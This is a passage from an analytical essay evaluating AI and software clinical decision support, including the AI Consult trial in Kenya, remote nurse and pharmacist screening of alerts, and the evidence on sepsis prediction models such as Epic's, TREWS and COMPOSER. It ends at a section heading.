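*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. It randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

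Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI Consult group and 24 to the other. The adjusted estimate is better, and it is compatible with a useful benefit or none.

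Records were again better with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from reviewers were 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool took up much less time than in the first study.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of their responses justified, which suggests it often thought partial compliance was not enough. This is nearly the opposite of the Seoul ED, where physicians were usually right to ignore the alerts. A newer model than GPT-4o would give better advice, but the quality of the advice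 doesn't seem to have been the main problem here.

### Why better plans may not change outcomes

Treatment failures were rare, so the trial could have detected only a large effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The first study had found 13% to 16% fewer errors, so there was little reason to expect half as many failures. A trial would need about 95,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction from 2%, with the same allowance for patients who share a clinician. Deaths and hospitalizations were even rarer, affecting 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other.

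Most errors identified by raters also seem to do no visible harm within two weeks. The first study's ratings imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. Even if a treatment error caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would have led to one. At that rate, preventing seven treatment errors per 100 visits, as AI Consult did, would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial estimated five fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which is what we would expect if the first study was right and most of the errors were minor.

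Untreated high blood pressure rarely harms anyone within 14 days, and a missing follow-up plan may not matter until the patient gets worse. Tracking patients for longer could show a benefit from correcting these errors, although the trial found no improvement in how often clinicians diagnosed or started treating high blood pressure.

The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, and a more complete plan gets a better rating even if the patient gets the same drugs. In the groups of patients that the researchers examined closely, clinicians with AI Consult were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly. But those groups were small, and spending on antibiotics fell slightly, by about 15 cents a patient, so the care probably changed somewhat.

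The comparison may also have understated the benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could learn from one another, and Penda already audited its care more than most clinics do. The researchers added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda had coached clinicians intensively during the first study.

Measures of how patients feel also have problems. In the first study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said a week later that they were not better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied with getting the pills they wanted.

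The first study's safety reports include two deaths in which an alert might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without AI Consult and never saw the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but pop-ups did not always appear early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Cases like these are the best reason to interrupt a clinician, but they are too rare to affect an average over thousands of visits for problems such as coughs and fevers.

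Bad outcomes would be more common in an ED than in the trial. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, and only 1.5% of those it enrolled were over 55. In a department where 10% of patients had a bad outcome, a trial could detect a 15% reduction with about 17,500 patients instead of 95,000.

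## Moving the check to other staff or a later hour

The ED physician in the earlier example had time for ten checks in a shift. A nurse with no patients of her own could make about 100 in seven working hours, at four minutes each. She could dismiss most items and phone the physician about the few that matter.

The hypothetical sepsis tool flagged 114 of 1,000 patients, 16 of them correctly. If a screening nurse recognizes 90% of the true cases among the flags and dismisses 80% of the false alarms, she makes 34 calls. Of those calls, 42% concern a patient with sepsis, compared with 14% of the original flags.

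But a true case now has to get through two filters:

*overall sensitivity = sensitivity of the tool × sensitivity of the screener*

The tool flags 80% of sepsis cases and the nurse passes on 90% of those, so together they catch 72%, and the department misses one or two more cases per 1,000 patients than it would with the tool alone. The nurse is still worth having if physicians respond much better to her calls than to prompts. Physicians in Seoul acted on about half of the relevant drug alerts. If ED physicians did the same with sepsis prompts, the tool alone would help 8 of the 20 patients with sepsis in every 1,000. If they acted on 90% of the nurse's calls, the tool and nurse together would help 13.

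### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

The largest evaluation of this arrangement comes from hospital wards, although about 94% of the patients who triggered an alert had come in through an ED. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the Advance Alert Monitor program at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and it issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%.

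In a pilot at two hospitals, ward staff saw the scores on their own screens. Kaiser then removed the scores from those screens and sent the alerts to a remote nurse instead (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, 2020). The remote nurse reads the patient's chart, then goes over the case with the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who specializes in patients who are suddenly getting worse. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and consults the physician, who may move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. Afterward, the remote nurse checks the chart to confirm that these steps were taken. According to AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), the rapid-response nurse has three hours to act, and compliance with the required steps has stayed above 90%.

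Kaiser started the program at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. This allowed Escobar and colleagues to compare patients whose alerts reached a nurse with patients whose scores would have triggered an alert at hospitals that did not have the program yet. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the patients whose alerts reached a nurse had died, compared with 20.4% of the patients at hospitals without the program. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

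That is a large effect, but Kaiser did not randomize patients, and Escobar and colleagues could not find what had produced it. Vital-sign measurements and treatments hardly differed between the groups, and Escobar's team can't rule out a general change in hospital culture. Intensive care admissions fell by 9% among patients who triggered an alert, but also by 6% among those who never did, which suggests that something else was changing too. However, deaths did not clearly fall among patients without alerts, and one would expect them to if the whole hospital had improved.

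The alerts also had a sensitivity of only 49%, so the remote nurses never heard about half of the patients who deteriorated.

Kaiser's screening takes little staff time compared with the response. The program handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day. AHRQ reports that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, enough to keep one on duty around the clock (168 hours a week divided by 40). That is about 11 hours of rapid-response staffing per alert. These nurses also visit high-risk patients on their own initiative, and some of the benefit may come from having an experienced nurse free to do that.

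### Sepsis Watch in the ED

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a similar system that Duke University Hospital built for its ED and launched in November 2018. A neural network updates every patient's risk of sepsis each hour, and a separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. The department had about 200 visits a day, and on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and 7 more were at high risk.

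At Duke, a rapid-response nurse carries the list of flagged patients on a tablet while doing her other work around the hospital, and hands the tablet over after 12 hours. She reads the patients' charts and phones the ED attending physician, who decides whether to treat for sepsis. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and tracks whether tests are done and antibiotics are given on time. Duke chose its alert threshold so that one nurse would get no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour.

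The reviewing nurse examines the case and the physician has the power to act, so the review depends on the call between them. At first, the reviewing nurse also reported overdue treatments to a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. Duke soon had the reviewing nurse call the bedside nurse directly. Removing a step is worth the trouble because, if each step works 95% of the time, a chain of four steps works 81% of the time and a chain of five works 77% of the time.

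Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, 2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven ED physicians. The physicians paid more attention to the nurses' phone calls than to pop-ups, but still resented the interruption. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The nurses learned to cover several patients in one call and to avoid calling during shift changes.

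The calls also caused delays. A nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation. Others waited to phone about high-risk patients until more information was in the chart, which used up part of the warning time the model had provided.

Some calls gave physicians little new information. One physician noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to prompt a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, presumably because the model treated the order as a sign of sepsis. Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whose physicians had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

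The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour sepsis treatment standard. But Sendak and colleagues give a starting rate of 51% for antibiotics, lactate and blood cultures within three hours. A rate of 51% can't double, so the institute must be using a stricter measure or a different sample. The claim also has no comparison group. Physicians may have improved partly because they expected a call. One told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the Sepsis Watch nurses looking down from upstairs.

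### The crisis-nurse trial

A randomized trial on the wards of an American academic hospital tested whether a sepsis alert works when it goes to a dedicated recipient. Software identified patients who met criteria for severe sepsis and sent a crisis nurse a text page about a randomly chosen half of them. These nurses had intensive care training and circulated through the hospital helping with deteriorating patients. Medical teams also received the page, but surgical teams had opted out. The nurse was supposed to go to the bedside and discuss the patient with the physician, and could order blood cultures and a repeat lactate test if the team was unavailable.

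The main outcome, a new antibiotic order within three hours, occurred for 35.0% of 595 patients with live alerts and 36.7% of 528 patients whose alerts nobody received. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and fluid treatment also did not differ significantly between the groups.

The main problem was that the alerts came too late, not that they were false, since about 61% were correct. Two-thirds of the patients were already taking broad-spectrum antibiotics, and many physicians said the page did not reflect a real change in the patient's condition. Kaiser's software, by contrast, is designed to warn staff up to 12 hours ahead. Kaiser's remote nurses also screened the alerts before ward staff heard about them, whereas the crisis nurses received every page.

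The trial was also too small to exclude a modest benefit. The researchers had hoped for a four-point rise in antibiotic orders and planned to enroll 3,000 patients, but the hospital ended randomization early to extend the alert to everyone. The result is compatible with a change ranging from about seven points fewer orders to four points more. Still, the only randomized comparison in this section found no benefit, and the impressive results come from studies with weaker designs.

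UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, is another example of the weaker kind. The Colorado Sun (2023) reports that UCHealth moved its alerts to a remote center after a three-month pilot with bedside staff brought no improvement. Intensive care nurses at the center each watch up to 500 patients and can see into their rooms by camera. UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* reports that the time to antibiotics fell from 94 minutes to 45. Nobody controlled for other changes, and UCHealth's estimates of the lives it saves by treating sepsis earlier range from 211 to 375 a year.

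Newer evaluations do not settle whether a screening nurse is useful. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions of Duke's model in another health system's EDs, but not the phone calls. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that a widely used sepsis model produced many alerts and had a low positive predictive value. It advises hospitals to plan how they will handle false alarms, and a screening nurse is one way to do so.

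*Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* (2025) measured deaths among hospital patients who went to intensive care after a call to an emergency team. After the hospital introduced wearable sensors and a new response procedure, the death rate fell from 11.5% to 7.8%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.084). Patients were also less ill when they arrived in intensive care. Earlier calls may have saved some of them, or may have brought in patients who would have survived anyway, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

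### What the remote nurse can't see

Staff who check from elsewhere lack some of what bedside staff know. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), ward nurses rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, and the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A remote nurse learns of that worry only if someone records it or she phones to ask. One of Duke's nurses said she did not argue when a physician dismissed sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and she was "looking at a computer screen".

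Remote staff can also make work for the people at the bedside. In a survey of 880 American nurses, 57% said that virtual nursing did not reduce their workload, although about as many thought it improved care (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Virtual nursing programs get mixed reviews in Penn Nursing study*, 2026). The survey covered all kinds of remote nursing, including help with discharge instructions. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who is checking one patient when a remote nurse sends her to another.

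### How many screeners a department needs

Suppose an ED has 200 visits a day and uses the invented sepsis tool, which flags about 23 of them. The screening nurse spends six minutes on each flagged chart. She passes along about seven patients and spends another ten minutes on each for the call and a later look at the chart. The total is about 3.4 hours of work a day.

The flags arrive at all hours, though, so the department needs a nurse available 24 hours a day. That takes 4.2 full-time nurses, before allowing for holidays or illness, and the nurse on duty would spend only 14% of her shift screening. Duke dealt with this by giving the job to a nurse who had other duties. Several departments could also share one nurse. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that flags arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to screen.

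| Departments sharing one nurse | Share of her time in use | Full-time nurses per department | Average wait before she opens a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4.2 | 1.5 minutes |
| 3 | 43% | 1.4 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 71% | 0.8 | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 85% | 0.7 | 52 minutes |

Going from five departments to six saves little money and more than doubles the average wait. Waits would be longest on busy evenings, which the average doesn't show.

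A department could instead cover only part of the day. AACN's *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance* describes a team, staffed partly by critical care nurses recovering from injuries, that screens patients at two hospitals and two EDs. Software narrows about 500 patients to 50, and the nurses read those charts. They guarantee screening only from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., because those hours are easy to staff. Covering six hours a day takes about one full-time nurse, but a patient flagged at 4 p.m. might wait 17 hours for a chart review.

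Screening every output would take at least 10 full-time nurses, even if they never paused between items. With 12 outputs per visit, as in the earlier example, 200 visits produce 2,400 outputs a day, and checking them at 90 seconds each takes 60 hours. If software first picks out the most doubtful tenth, the checks take six hours a day. Moving the work to other staff therefore doesn't remove the need for a ranked list, although the list can be much longer than ten items.

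### Pharmacists

A pharmacist can screen drug orders in the same way. She compares the order and the software's warnings with the patient's record, then either releases the order or phones the prescriber.

The Seoul ED had about 185 visits and 188 drug alerts a day. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each alert could read them all in just over three hours. If 7.3% were relevant, as in Park and colleagues' sample, the pharmacist would need to phone a physician about roughly 14 alerts a day. Harder cases would take longer than a minute, but this still looks like one of the better uses of staff time available to an ED.

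Whether physicians would follow her advice is less clear. Hussain and colleagues' comparison gives some support for delivering advice through a coworker rather than a pop-up. But in the Philadelphia trial of the warfarin alert, pharmacists' phone calls alone seldom stopped the dangerous combination. The researchers' ten-minute limit may be too short to judge a phone call, however.

The pharmacist would also have to choose which errors to phone about. If the pharmacist in the Sydney study had phoned physicians about every error, nearly seven in eight calls would have concerned legal or procedural faults, and physicians might have learned to discount the calls as they do alerts.

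Time is the main limit in an ED. A patient in severe pain or with suspected sepsis can't wait for a pharmacist to reach the order, so the pharmacist will see some orders only after the first dose. Whether she can still prevent harm depends on the drug. If Marian's physician had kept the original antibiotic, a pharmacist who noticed the interaction with warfarin an hour after the first tablet could have prevented most of the harm, because the effect usually builds up over several days. For a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, a check an hour after a penicillin injection would be far too late.

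### The next day

Some checks can wait until morning, when more staff are available and the department is often quieter. Waiting works only if an error's harm develops slowly or staff can still undo it.

| Check | When it finds the error | What staff can still correct | What is often too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote nurse reads a sepsis flag | Minutes to hours after the flag | Treatment that has not started, or a planned discharge | Damage during the hours already lost |
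| Pharmacist reads an order before the first dose | Minutes after the order | The whole order | Harm from the wait itself, if the drug was urgent |
| Pharmacist reads an order after the first dose | Hours after the order | The remaining doses and the monitoring | A severe reaction to the first dose |
| Radiologist rereads a night scan | The next morning | A missed minor fracture, or a lung nodule that needs follow-up | A stroke, or a bleed that has grown overnight |
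| Nurse reviews discharged patients | One or two days later | A wrong medication list, antibiotic or follow-up plan | A long wait at triage, or a missed heart attack |

In next-day review of scans, staff follow up on cases where two readings disagree. An ED physician reads an X-ray at night, perhaps with a software flag, and treats the patient accordingly. A radiologist reads it the next morning, and somebody compares the two readings. If the department takes 60 such images a night and the readings differ in a way that matters for 3% of them (both figures invented), staff have about two patients to call. This short list requires no extra readings, because the radiologist would have read the images anyway.

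The comparison is useful only if the radiologist knows or can find out what the ED physician concluded. It also helps if she reads the image before seeing the software's flag, because if both readers follow the same wrong flag, they will agree and the patient won't get on the list.

The last step, following up on discrepancies with patients, is the weakest. Each morning, someone has to take responsibility for the list, reach each patient, and record what the patient agreed to do. A discrepancy may be found but never acted on because the phone number is out of date, or because the radiologist assumes that the ED will call while the ED assumes that the family doctor will.

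Reviewing the charts of discharged patients takes more effort because there is no second reading to compare. A nurse with three and a half hours could review about 20 patients at ten minutes each, so a department that sends home 140 a day would have to rank them. Patients seem to be good candidates if they take blood thinners, have test results that arrived after they left, or have a drug change listed in their notes.

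A phone call also gives remote staff some of the knowledge they lack. When the nurse asks Marian to read out the labels on her pill bottles, she learns something she could not find in the chart. Another physician relied on the false line about warfarin a week later, so a call the next day would have been early enough to prevent that harm. It would have been too late to change the two hours Marian spent in the waiting room at level 3.

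### A second program as the first checker

A second program, instead of a nurse, could read each output first and pass on only what looks wrong. It could compare a draft note with the recording and the medication list, or a recommendation with the laboratory results, and show a clinician the lines that conflict. The program costs little to run, and using it for the first check doesn't take a nurse away from other patients.

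The best measurements come from outside the ED, and they vary widely. Penda's AI Consult is a program of this kind, but it checks clinicians instead of software. Raters judged that a third of the records it marked green contained a treatment error, which anyone who skipped those records would have missed.

Qiu and colleagues' model caught 97% of its own errors, but only by sending clinicians half of all its diagnoses. At that rate, the physician in the earlier example would receive 108 of the 216 outputs and have time to check ten, so a checker's sensitivity means little unless we also know how many items it passes on.

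Two programs may also fail on the same items. Suppose both answer the same question and each is wrong 10% of the time, and a clinician looks only where they disagree. If they make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, then

*chance that the checker misses an error = p + r × (1 − p)*

where *p* is the error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors (*r* = 0), the checker misses 10% of the first program's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 it misses 55%, although it is no less accurate than before.

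Two models' errors will probably be somewhat correlated. Language models learn from much of the same text, which tends to describe diseases in their typical forms, so both models may overlook an unusual presentation. If both learned from hospital records in which nurses rated some group of patients as less urgent than they were, both will probably repeat that error. Buying the second model from another company may help with errors specific to one company's training, but not with errors that come from shared data.

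Both programs may also lack the same information. For several patients, every run of Qiu and colleagues' model erred because scans were missing, and a different model would have lacked those scans too.

So giving the checker different information probably matters more than using a different model. A simple rule that compares the drugs in a draft note with what the pharmacy has dispensed would catch the line about Marian's warfarin. A far more capable program would miss it if given only the draft and a medication list altered to match, because the two documents would agree.

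## Sepsis alerts as the most tested case

At Duke, a nurse screens the software's sepsis alerts before phoning a physician. Many other hospitals send such alerts straight to the nurses and physicians treating the patient. Researchers have studied sepsis alerts across hundreds of thousands of visits and in several randomized trials, enough to compare how often staff respond to them with how much patients benefit.

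### Why sepsis is hard to catch early

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it reacts to an infection. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Antibiotics, fluids and treatment of the source (draining an abscess, for example) work better the earlier they start. American hospitals therefore track a "bundle" of steps due within three hours, including blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics.

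*Effect of automated real-time feedback on early sepsis care* (2022), the ISRCTN registry entry for a trial at Massachusetts General Hospital, cites a study in which mortality was 4% higher for each hour of delay in completing the bundle. For patients with a 10% risk of death, that is an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or one extra death for every 250 patients who wait an hour longer. The added risk is probably much higher than this average for patients in shock and very small for the rest.

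The early signs of sepsis are fever, a fast pulse, fast breathing and confusion, all of which have many other causes. Marian has a fever and seems more confused than she did an hour ago. Her urinary infection may be turning into sepsis, or she may be bleeding inside the skull after her fall. Laboratory results would help, but triage nurses in British EDs usually start sepsis treatment pathways before any are available, according to *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care*.

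Simple screening rules count abnormal signs. SIRS uses temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count, and is positive if at least two of the four are abnormal. Someone with flu can easily meet these criteria. A shorter rule, qSOFA, is positive if a patient has at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

No single test can confirm afterward who had sepsis. Researchers usually require a rise of two points on SOFA, a score of organ damage, in a patient with a suspected infection. They infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore doesn't count as a case, which makes software look more sensitive than it is. If an alert prompts a physician to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders can also help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then appears to have predicted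 the case.

### Epic's models

Epic, which supplies sepsis models to its customers, has 43.7% of the American market for acute care records software, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the first version of Epic's model using 145,885 adult visits to two county EDs in Houston in 2023. A pop-up appeared when a nurse or physician opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached Epic's recommended threshold.

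The alert appeared in 7,183 visits (4.9%), or about ten patients per department per day. Sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of them, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Ostermayer and colleagues give a sensitivity of 14.7% for this six-hour window, but their calculation leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came at some other time. Of all 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 10% had an alert in the six hours before it began.

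The results look better if any alert during the hospital stay counts, with a sensitivity of 41.5% and a positive predictive value of 31.4%. But half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. (The paper also says that 1,126 alerts came six hours or less before sepsis, which doesn't fit with the 550. At the higher count, 21% of patients with sepsis had a timely warning, which is still few.)

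The alerts may have come late because the model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% with data from the whole stay, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUCs, for which 50% is no better than guessing. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

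In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 ED and hospital visits at four health systems, with thresholds chosen to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

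That is a real improvement, but the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because they met the definition in the first hour, before a blood count was available. An ED still has to recognize those patients. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether one counts patients or prompts. Counting each patient once, staff at the four systems would evaluate four to eight patients for each case of sepsis. If every score above the threshold counts as a prompt, and sepsis must follow within four hours, they would evaluate 24 to 69 prompts per case. The model recalculates every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for four hours produces 16 high scores. The study recommends silencing repeat alerts and simulates an eight-hour silence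 after each alert. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, and more than 100 still used the first.

Sepsis is even harder to detect in children because so few of them have it. TechTarget reports on a study of Epic's pediatric model at eight New York facilities, which had 189 cases of sepsis in 166,943 ED visits. The model caught 36% of the cases (22% among Black children), and 3% of its alerts were correct. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged children who did not have sepsis, was 99%. This offers little reassurance, because software that never alerted would score 99.9%.

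### TREWS and the problem with confirmed alerts

Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and introduced it at five hospitals. When TREWS issues an alert, the clinician can open a page showing the reasons for the alert and enter whether she thinks the patient has sepsis.

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). It flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 sepsis cases (82%), so about a quarter of flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of flagged patients, 73% within three hours. ED staff were more likely than other staff to respond in time, and both groups were less likely to do so after a day with many alerts.

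In these evaluations, clinicians did some of the screening that a nurse does at Duke. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and about half of the patients they confirmed had sepsis, twice the share among all flagged patients. But they did not confirm 29% of the patients with sepsis whose alerts they evaluated. TREWS and the clinicians together identified 55% of all sepsis cases. Some of the other patients with sepsis may not have looked septic yet when the clinician responded to the alert.

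Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarizes the mortality results for 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, confirmation within three hours was associated with mortality 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%).

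These figures are often the main argument for sepsis alerts, but they come from a non-randomized comparison between patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed and patients whose alerts they dismissed or left unanswered. Physicians confirm an alert when the patient looks septic to them, and they would probably have treated that patient promptly without the alert.

Suppose an alert has no effect, and 600 of 1,000 patients with sepsis have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death. The other 400 have unusual symptoms and a 20% risk. Physicians confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 30% for the second.

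| | Obvious sepsis | Unusual sepsis | Total | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 480 | 120 | 600 | 72 (12%) |
| Not confirmed | 120 | 280 | 400 | 68 (17%) |

Mortality is 29% lower in the confirmed group, although the alert saved nobody.

The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, which would remove much of this if the records described the patients fully, but they can't adjust for how a patient looked from the doorway. Their data show that the two groups differed. Clinicians more often dismissed true alerts when key symptoms were missing, when the patient was acutely ill in other ways, and in the evening or at night. Any of these could worsen the outcome without the alert playing a part.

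The effect also looks too large for earlier treatment alone to explain. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, treating patients 1.85 hours sooner should lower it by about 7%, which is less than half of the 18.7% reduction. Confirmation may have led to better care in other ways, but differences between the patients are at least as likely to explain the rest.

### COMPOSER

The University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER, the sepsis model mentioned earlier that can decline to make a prediction, and introduced it at two EDs in December 2022. Alerts went to nurses, who open charts more often than physicians do, and the nurse decided whether to involve the physician.

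There were 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% without answering, and in over half of cases they answered that they would notify the physician immediately. This response rate is among the best in this literature, and the demand on each recipient was among the lightest.

Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 patients with sepsis in the five months after the alert's launch with 5,065 from the two years before. Mortality after the launch was 9.5%, against the 11.4% expected without the alert (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), based on a statistical model of earlier trends. That difference would mean 22 lives saved, but the drop from the actual rate before the launch, 10.3%, was smaller. The improvement appeared at only one of the two hospitals.

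It is also hard to see how the alert could have saved so many patients. Antibiotics reached 84.6% of patients within three hours, against an expected 82.8%, or about 21 more patients. To account for the lives reportedly saved, nearly all 21 would have had to survive because of the timely treatment. Other patients may have received antibiotics sooner without this changing whether they met the three-hour limit, and more patients in shock got enough fluid, but these effects seem unlikely to make up the difference.

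Boussina and colleagues suggest that the nurses' calls explain the benefit, because patients whose nurse promised to notify the physician received antibiotics about seven hours sooner than those whose nurse suspected no infection. But patients whose nurse said treatment was already under way also received antibiotics sooner than that group, by about six hours, and the alert can't have caused that difference. The nurses' answers therefore seem mainly to show which patients looked infected.

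In a 2026 press release, Clairyon, which now sells COMPOSER, describes it as "proven to significantly reduce sepsis mortality." But the study's design does not allow firm conclusions about cause, according to the paper.

Other nonrandomized studies give similar figures. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients, and only one was a randomized trial. According to AONL's *Sepsis alert systems in EDs tied to improved outcomes, study finds*, the alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% reduction in London hospitals. As with the studies of screening nurses, other changes at the same hospitals could explain these results.

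### A language model for the doubtful cases

In 2024, the San Diego team added a language model to COMPOSER, which had used only structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A risk score of 0.75 or more still triggers an alert directly. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model reads the clinical notes and extracts signs and symptoms. A separate calculator uses these to rank sepsis against conditions that resemble it. Staff then get an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

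| | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, past records | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| With the language model, past records | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| COMPOSER alone, live test | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| With the language model, live test | 70.8% | 58.2% |

In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to four. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, had a sensitivity of only 34.4% when it had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, so the gain comes from using it where the first model is unsure. This is the same principle as ranking a short list by uncertainty, except that another program does the checking. Mixtral 8x7B is an open model that was far from the best available even then, and a current model might well do better.

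A hospital is unlikely to see a positive predictive value of 58% in its own ED, because about 17% of the patients in these tests had sepsis, compared with 3.7% in the Houston EDs. If the system gave false alarms at the same rate among all ED patients, its positive predictive value would fall to around 18% to 20% where 3.7% of patients had sepsis. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the additional patients would be easy to rule out.

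Some false alarms were useful too. Two of the study's authors read the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. They knew that the software had flagged these patients, which may have influenced their judgment.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that the share of alerts answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22% after the two EDs switched to the new version in August 2024. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

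In the study, the number of alerts nearly doubled after the switch, from 127 a month (2,539 over 20 months) to 247 a month (1,978 over eight months). Nurses would have seen about 49 alerts a month that they considered baseless, up from 35, even though the percentage of such alerts fell. But the earlier figure of 235 alerts a month for the old version suggests that the two studies count alerts differently, so the rise may not be real.

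### What the randomized trials found

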